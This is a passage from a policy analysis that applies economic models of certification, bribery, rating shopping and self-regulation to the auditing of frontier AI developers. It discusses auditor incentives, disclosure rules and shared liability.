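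Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need a long time to learn about a client. This would suit evaluators who work inside AI companies, since they need months to understand a developer's systems. An outside body could still choose the evaluators and move them to another company after two or three years. Longer assignments give evaluators more time to become sympathetic to the company, but frequent changes would waste much of what they had learned.

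#### Too few qualified people

The engineering colleges in Gujarat had the skills to repeat an audit and did not compete with the auditors. Few organizations could fill that role for frontier AI. If METR and Apollo Research checked each other's work, each might hesitate to criticize the other because its own work would soon be checked in return. Government institutes such as CAISI would be better checkers, although they also have limited staff.

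The checkers would also need their own access to the developer's information, because a second team given the same misleading documents as the first auditor will probably reach the same wrong conclusion. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

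#### No agreed reading

A pollution reading has a unit, a legal limit and a standard way of measuring it, but two honest AI testers can easily get different results, as happened in CAISI's own two cyber tests of GLM-5.2. A bonus for matching the checker's result would therefore partly reward auditors for using the same test as the checker or guessing what the checker would find. It could also discourage the unusual methods most likely to reveal a new danger.

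Some parts of an AI audit do have right answers. A checker can confirm that the auditor ran the tests, rescore a sample of the model's answers, and see whether a reported jailbreak still works. This would catch the kind of fabrication that was common in Gujarat. The developer would have to keep the audited version available, because a different result two weeks later might only mean that the model had changed.

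AI auditors can also be tested in a way that would be hard with factory auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which whoever hires the auditor randomly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. A public institute could train a hidden dangerous behavior into some copies of a model and give auditors a mixture of altered and ordinary copies. If an auditor passed six of 20 altered copies, its rate of passing unsafe models on that test would be 30%. The auditors shouldn't know which copies are altered or what kind of flaw to expect. Deliberate flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, in which case the auditor would pass unsafe models more often in real audits than in the test.

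## Economic models of certifiers funded by those they certify

The Gujarat trial changed several incentives at once, but economists can use a mathematical model to study each one separately, because they choose what every participant in the model knows and wants. The results apply to AI only to the extent that those assumptions do.

### A certificate that tells buyers nothing

A certifier can follow its own rules honestly, charge a high fee and still give buyers no information. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied a monopoly certifier that sets its fee, commits in advance to a rule for how much it will reveal, and cannot lie. Sellers know the quality of their products and buyers do not. Buyers can see who has a certificate and pay what they expect a product to be worth.

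Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the certifier passes everybody who applies:

1. Buyers assume that a seller without a certificate has the worst quality, so they pay 0.
2. If all sellers apply, certified products are worth 0.5 on average, and buyers pay 0.5.
3. Every seller will therefore pay up to 0.5 for a certificate.
4. The certifier charges 0.5 and takes the sellers' entire income.

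With no certifier, every product would have sold for 0.5 anyway, so the certificate adds nothing except a fee.

If the certificate fully revealed quality, the certifier's best flat fee would be 0.25, and only sellers with quality above 0.5 would pay it. The certifier would collect 0.125 per seller in the market, a quarter of what it earns from a certificate that reveals nothing. More generally, Lizzeri found that a monopoly certifier may reveal only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, while competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

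This result depends on sellers knowing their own quality. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) points out that Lizzeri's certifier would earn nothing if sellers didn't know their quality, because a seller who declined a certificate would no longer seem to be hiding something.

AI developers know some of a model's risks but not all of them. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) analyzes this intermediate case, in which a certifier can reveal what sellers already know and can also run tests that discover something new. A monopoly certifier fully reveals what sellers know. It can do this by offering the same certificate, without test results, at many prices, so that a seller's choice of price shows how confident it is. But the monopoly limits testing, because less confident sellers will pay little for a revealing test, and if the certifier lowers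 the price for them, confident sellers want the lower price too. In one of the paper's examples, the certifier provides no test results, although full testing would raise the total value of trade from 1/3 to 1/2. This is worrying for AI because an auditor is most useful when it finds a danger the developer missed.

A certifier that sells many small tests may have the opposite incentive. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) models sellers who don't know their own quality, buy tests in secret and show only the good results. The certifier can then guarantee itself the most income by selling separate tests that together reveal almost everything. In one example, a plot of land is stable if either of two independent checks comes out well. A single complete report guarantees the certifier an income of about 0.19, while two separate reports guarantee about 0.25. The advantage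 disappears in a second example, where the land is stable only if both checks come out well. AI safety is closer to the second example, since a model that refuses to help with weapons but helps hackers is not safe. Selling a separate test for each danger may therefore not be enough to make full disclosure profitable.

Lizzeri's first step, that buyers assume the worst about uncertified products, is the hardest to believe for AI. Companies already buy models that have no safety certificate, and few seem to assume the worst. Suppose buyers valued every uncertified product at 0.5. An empty certificate would be worth nothing to sellers. A certificate that fully revealed quality and was priced at 0.25 would attract sellers with quality above 0.75, and the certifier would earn an average of 0.0625 across all sellers. If nobody expects a certificate, the certifier has to reveal some information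 to make money. It could reveal less once customers or governments demanded a certificate without asking what it covered.

Rules about fees can also affect how much a certifier reveals. If a certifier could charge each seller according to the quality it found, it could reveal everything and still collect 0.5 on average. *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier restricted to flat fees can make the same profit by revealing less. This is a reason to combine a flat fee with a rule on what the auditor must publish. It isn't a good argument for letting AI auditors charge more for better results, because Pollrich and Strausz assume that the certifier never lies.

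Lizzeri's original model also takes quality as fixed. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) allows sellers to improve their products. It finds that a certifier gives sellers more reason to do so, but quality stays below the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

### Reputation and the price of a false pass

A certifier may stay honest to protect its future income. In Strausz (2004), *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, a certifier can measure a product's quality perfectly, but can take a bribe to certify it as better than it is. Buyers learn the true quality after using the product. If they catch the certifier in one lie, they never trust it again, so its business becomes worthless.

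The certifier therefore compares one payment now with all its future profits. For a certifier with several clients a year, the condition for honesty is:

G ≤ n × π × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Here G is the gain from one false pass, n is the number of clients per year and π is the yearly profit from each. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar that arrives in a year. With δ = 0.9, all future profits together are worth nine times one year's profit. The table uses π = $100,000.

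| | Five clients | Five hundred clients |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per year | $500,000 | $50 million |
| Largest bribe the certifier would refuse | $4.5 million | $450 million |
| The same, if only 5% of false passes come to light | $225,000 | $22.5 million |

If a false pass were worth $6 million and buyers always discovered it, the small certifier would need a discount factor of at least 0.92 to stay honest, while the large one would need only 0.11.

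A frontier developer could easily gain more than $4.5 million by releasing a major model on time. It would have trouble bribing a certifier openly, but it could offer consulting work or early access to its next model. Strausz allows for this by assuming that the certifier values an indirect bribe at less than it costs the client, which makes honesty easier to sustain.

Having many clients helps deter a certifier from selling an occasional false pass, but gives no extra protection against selling one to every client at once. If the large certifier sold a false pass to all 500 clients in the same year, its gain would also be 500 times as large. The number of clients would cancel out, and the certifier would stay honest only if each false pass were worth less than $900,000.

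There will never be 500 frontier developers, but an auditor could have hundreds of clients in other industries. A scandal over one AI model would endanger much more income for that auditor than a specialist like METR could lose. The specialist may still be the better choice if the larger auditor can't find the dangers. Non-profit staff may also care about more than future fees.

Strausz concludes that honest certification requires high fees, sometimes higher than a monopoly would otherwise charge, because low fees leave the certifier too little future profit to protect. Honest certification is also easier to sustain when one certifier has all the clients. Strausz warns that the US law separating auditing from consulting after the Enron scandal may have made auditors easier to corrupt, since it reduced the future income they stood to lose. But that income encourages honesty only if it depends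 on the public's trust. A consulting contract that a client can cancel after an unfavorable audit discourages honesty.

The assumption that buyers discover every lie is very doubtful for catastrophic risks. A bad component soon breaks, but an AI model that could help build a biological weapon might be on sale for years before anybody misuses it that way. As the last row of the table shows, a certifier that is unlikely to be caught would accept a much smaller bribe. Checks that find false passes early would give a certifier more reason to protect its reputation.

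### Choosing a friendly certifier

A developer that can choose a sympathetic certifier may not need to bribe one. In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006), a seller picks a certifier, the certifier studies the product and gives an opinion, and users then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier approves less often, but its approval persuades more users. The seller therefore wants the friendliest certifier that users will still believe.

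*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) models how a certifier weighs the interests of users and sellers. A user's benefit is a + b + c, where a is the known strength of the product, b is its hidden quality and c is any concession the seller makes, such as cheaper licenses. The certifier approves the product if a + b + c + α × (the seller's profit) is at least zero. A higher α means that the certifier gives more weight to the seller's profit.

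Suppose a is −0.2, b is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the seller makes no concessions and its profit is 1.

- A certifier that cares only about users (α = 0) approves when b is at least 0.2, which is 40% of the time.
- A certifier with α = 0.8 approves when b is at least −0.6, which is 80% of the time.

Users who rely on the friendlier certifier break even on average, so they accept its approval and the seller chooses it. Half of the products it approves would leave users worse off than having no product, even though nobody has lied and users know exactly how friendly the certifier is.

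A seller with a weaker product needs a tougher certifier. If a falls to −0.4, users will believe a certifier only if α is 0.6 or less, and a certifier with α = 0.6 approves 60% of the time. Sellers with strong reputations can therefore use the friendliest certifiers, which would be a reason not to read too much into a famous AI developer's choice of auditor.

Chiao and colleagues tested some of these predictions on nearly 60 standards organizations, mostly using the organizations' patent rules. Organizations that favored technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them, and more mature technologies tended to go to owner-friendly organizations. These findings fit the theory but concern patent licenses, not safety. *Certifying New Technologies* adds that a standards organization certifies effectively only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. An association that answers only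 to developers would have trouble meeting this condition.

In all these models, users protect themselves by ignoring a certifier that is too friendly to the companies it certifies. That protection is weak when the harm falls on people other than the users. For example, a company might be happy with a coding model that also helps criminals attack hospitals, and it would have little reason to insist on a tougher certifier.

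### When sellers hide the bad verdicts

Credit rating agencies are a well-known example of issuer-pays certification, in which the company that wants a rating pays for it. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, wanted to explain why so many top-rated mortgage investments collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Their analysis has four main parts:

- An agency receives an imperfect signal of an investment's quality and proposes a rating.
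- The seller pays only if it wants the agency to publish the rating. Otherwise, it can try another agency.
- Some investors understand these incentives, but others take ratings at face value.
- An agency's reputation suffers if an investment it rated highly defaults.

An agency inflates a rating when the extra fee exceeds the expected damage to its reputation. This is more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer defaults expose bad ratings. It is also more likely for important clients. Bolton and colleagues cite a US government finding that 12 firms arranged 80% of the deals in a sample of mortgage securities, and other research showing that agencies rated large issuers more favorably. The frontier AI industry is even more concentrated than the market in that sample.

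Shopping for ratings does damage even if every certifier is honest. For instance, a developer could hire several certifiers like the strict one in the earlier example, whose errors are unrelated, and publish only a pass.

| Certifiers the developer can try | Unsafe models that get at least one pass | Chance that a model with a published pass is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 36% | 8% |
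| 5 | 67% | 14% |

If the developer had to publish both certifiers' verdicts, few unsafe models would have two passes, as in the earlier example of SAFA and CAISI. The same two tests can therefore make a certificate more or less informative, depending on who decides which verdicts to publish.

Bolton and colleagues recommend that sellers pay before they see the rating and that agencies publish every rating a seller requests. Payment in advance removes the agency's reward for inflating a rating, and publication prevents the seller from hiding an unfavorable one. They also want oversight of the agencies' methods, because an agency that has already been paid may do careless work. A similar rule for AI could require developers to register each audit before it starts, so that a missing result would be visible.

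Developers do not yet have many certifiers to choose from, but that could change if SAFA qualified many auditors. More auditors would ease the shortage of testers, but would also give developers more chances to get a passing result.

Economists disagree about whether competition among certifiers helps. In Lizzeri's model, it can produce full disclosure because certifiers can't lie and buyers draw the right conclusions. Strausz finds that competition makes certifiers less honest by dividing future fees among them. Bolton and colleagues find that two rating agencies can serve investors worse than one. This last result seems the most relevant to AI while developers can hide failed audits. If they had to publish every verdict, the case for several auditors would be much stronger, since one could catch what another missed.

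Sellers can also shop for an easy test. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) expect pass-or-fail certificates to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. They find that a public authority could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass.

### How weak sanctions attract careless firms

Deciding whether to join an association is another kind of shopping. Careless firms often have the most to gain from a good label, because buyers would otherwise be suspicious of them. Suppose membership costs $1 million. It is worth $10 million to a careful developer, which already follows the rules, and $14 million to a careless one, which plans to ignore them. If the association catches the careless developer and expels it, the developer loses $30 million.

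| Chance of being caught | Careful developer gains | Careless developer gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $9 million | $13 million |
| 10% | $9 million | $10 million |
| 50% | $9 million | Loses $2 million |

With no enforcement, or even with a 10% chance of being caught, the careless developer is more eager to join than the careful one. It stays out only when the chance of being caught is above about 43%. A higher membership fee makes the problem worse, since at $11 million with no enforcement, only the careless developer would join.

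This reasoning fits the record of TRUSTe and Responsible Care, but so far it doesn't fit the Frontier Model Forum, whose members scored better than other companies on both scorecards of their conduct. The Forum asks applicants for a safety framework, which would take a careless company some effort to produce. Its members were already the best-known developers, so membership may have added little to their reputations. A new scheme that had to recruit obscure companies would be at greater risk of attracting careless ones.

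### Just enough enforcement

A self-regulator that catches some cheats may still catch too few. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulator that decides how often to investigate its members for fraud and how to punish them, with the goal of making the members as well off as possible. The members compete for customers, who know how strict the enforcement is.

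Competition doesn't make the members want strict rules, even though customers prefer honest firms, because stricter checks lower the fee needed to keep a firm honest. In a simplified example, a broker could steal $100 from a customer but would lose both the money and the fee if caught. The broker stays honest only if the fee is large enough to be worth protecting. That fee is $100 if investigators check half of all transactions, but only $25 if they check 80%.

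Customers would prefer more checks even if they had to pay for them. At $20 per check, the average total cost would be $41 with checks on 80% of transactions and $110 with checks on half. The brokers prefer fewer checks because they keep the larger fee that results. No broker can win customers by charging less, since customers would expect a cheaper broker to steal. Control over enforcement therefore gives competing firms some of the power of a monopoly.

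The threat of government enforcement makes the self-regulator stricter, but only enough to keep the government from stepping in. If the government would step in whenever the self-regulator checked fewer than 60% of transactions, it would check 60%, even if customers wanted 80%. A standard written under such a threat therefore reflects what the government would tolerate more than what would be safe.

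*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* reports a laboratory experiment whose results matched these predictions. Government oversight largely offset the members' market power, even when the government was the less efficient investigator. This is some evidence against the argument that CAISI must match private testers' skills before it can supervise them.

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) find in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* that a self-regulator's investigations can replace the penalties that customers would have imposed by taking their business elsewhere, which may leave customers worse off. For example, a buyer might stop asking a developer questions because the developer belongs to SAFA.

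DeMarzo and colleagues assume a self-regulator with real power over its members. Since SAFA would be voluntary and has little government pressure behind it, it might enforce even less than their model predicts. Activists could supply some of the missing pressure. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, firms without an active regulator regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott. But activists can only boycott a company over conduct they know about, and outsiders can rarely see that a safety test was skipped.

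### If one company's disaster hurts them all

The best argument for trusting an industry association is that its members have a lot to lose from one another's mistakes. It has four premises:

- The public and legislators blame the whole industry when one company causes a disaster.
- The damage to other companies is larger than the cost of preventing it.
- Competitors can recognize dangerous conduct that outsiders would miss.
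- They can make a careless company change its behavior.

If all four premises hold, an association might be stricter than a government that understands less about the technology. The third premise is probably the most likely to hold for AI, because developers use similar methods and hire one another's staff.

Free-riding is the main difficulty. Suppose six developers would each lose $10 billion if any of them caused a disaster. One developer could delay a launch to finish its tests, which would cost it $200 million and reduce the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The delay would save it an expected $100 million and save the other five $500 million between them. Acting in its own interest, it would launch on time, although the group would be $400 million better off if it waited.

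All six members would gain from a rule that made everyone wait, since each would lose $200 million from its own delay but save $600 million from the lower risk. But each would gain even more by breaking the rule while the others kept it. A shared reputation therefore gives members a reason to want a strict association, but inspections and penalties are still needed to make them comply.

A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy, because companies may all prefer to keep a violation quiet if one company's disgrace hurts the others. Van Koten notes that theoretical work has found that self-regulators have incentives to set lax standards or cover up the violations they detect. An association might work hard to prevent disasters and still be a poor source of information about near misses.

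Shared liability could solve part of the free-rider problem. Trout's proposed mutual insurer, owned by the developers, could make a careless developer pay for the risk it creates. Suppose the disaster would also cause $40 billion in damage covered by the insurer. A developer that added one percentage point of risk should then pay $400 million more for insurance. Delaying the launch would cost only $200 million, so the developer would wait. Members would also gain less from secrecy, because hiding a problem would not reduce the bill.

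Insurance also helps when a disaster would cost more than a company owns. A developer with $10 billion in assets has little financial reason to care whether it causes $10 billion or $100 billion in damage, and Trout lists this among the distortions that insurers can correct. The proposed mandate would rule out pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover, because they would not spread the risk to anyone with a reason to inspect it. The weak point is that no current test could detect a one-percentage-point increase in risk from a launch, and an insurer that charged every developer the same premium would make them less careful.

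Making the certifier liable is less promising. In *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston find that when companies must have a certificate whatever it costs, raising the certifier's liability can reduce outsiders' trust. Holding companies liable for their own false statements deters such statements and increases trust.

The first premise of the shared-reputation argument is also uncertain for AI. Chemical plants looked alike to most people, but the leading AI developers are well known and advertise their differences on safety. A disaster at one developer might send customers to its competitors. Those competitors would then have conflicting incentives about preventing it, unless they expected legislators to punish the whole industry.

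### Predictions and evidence

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A dominant certifier reveals little | Partly borne out. TRUSTe's seal and Responsible Care's certificates said little about results, but neither case isolates the effect of monopoly |
| Certifiers with more clients are more honest | Untested. No study reported here compares certifiers by number of clients |
| Certifiers are lenient when clients choose and pay them | Borne out in Gujarat, though the trial changed pay and checks at the same time |
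| Companies publish passes and hide failures | Partly borne out. Chinese companies advertise CAICT certificates, while most bad grades are anonymous |
| Weak sanctions attract the worst firms | Borne out for TRUSTe and Responsible Care, but not for the Frontier Model Forum |
| Self-regulators enforce too little, and more under government threat | Partly borne out. The nuclear industry's body had a strong regulator behind it and a good record, but FINRA faces complaints of leniency despite its supervisor |
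| A shared reputation makes members police one another | Not borne out for pollution. Chemical companies shared a reputation, yet membership did not make the average plant cleaner |
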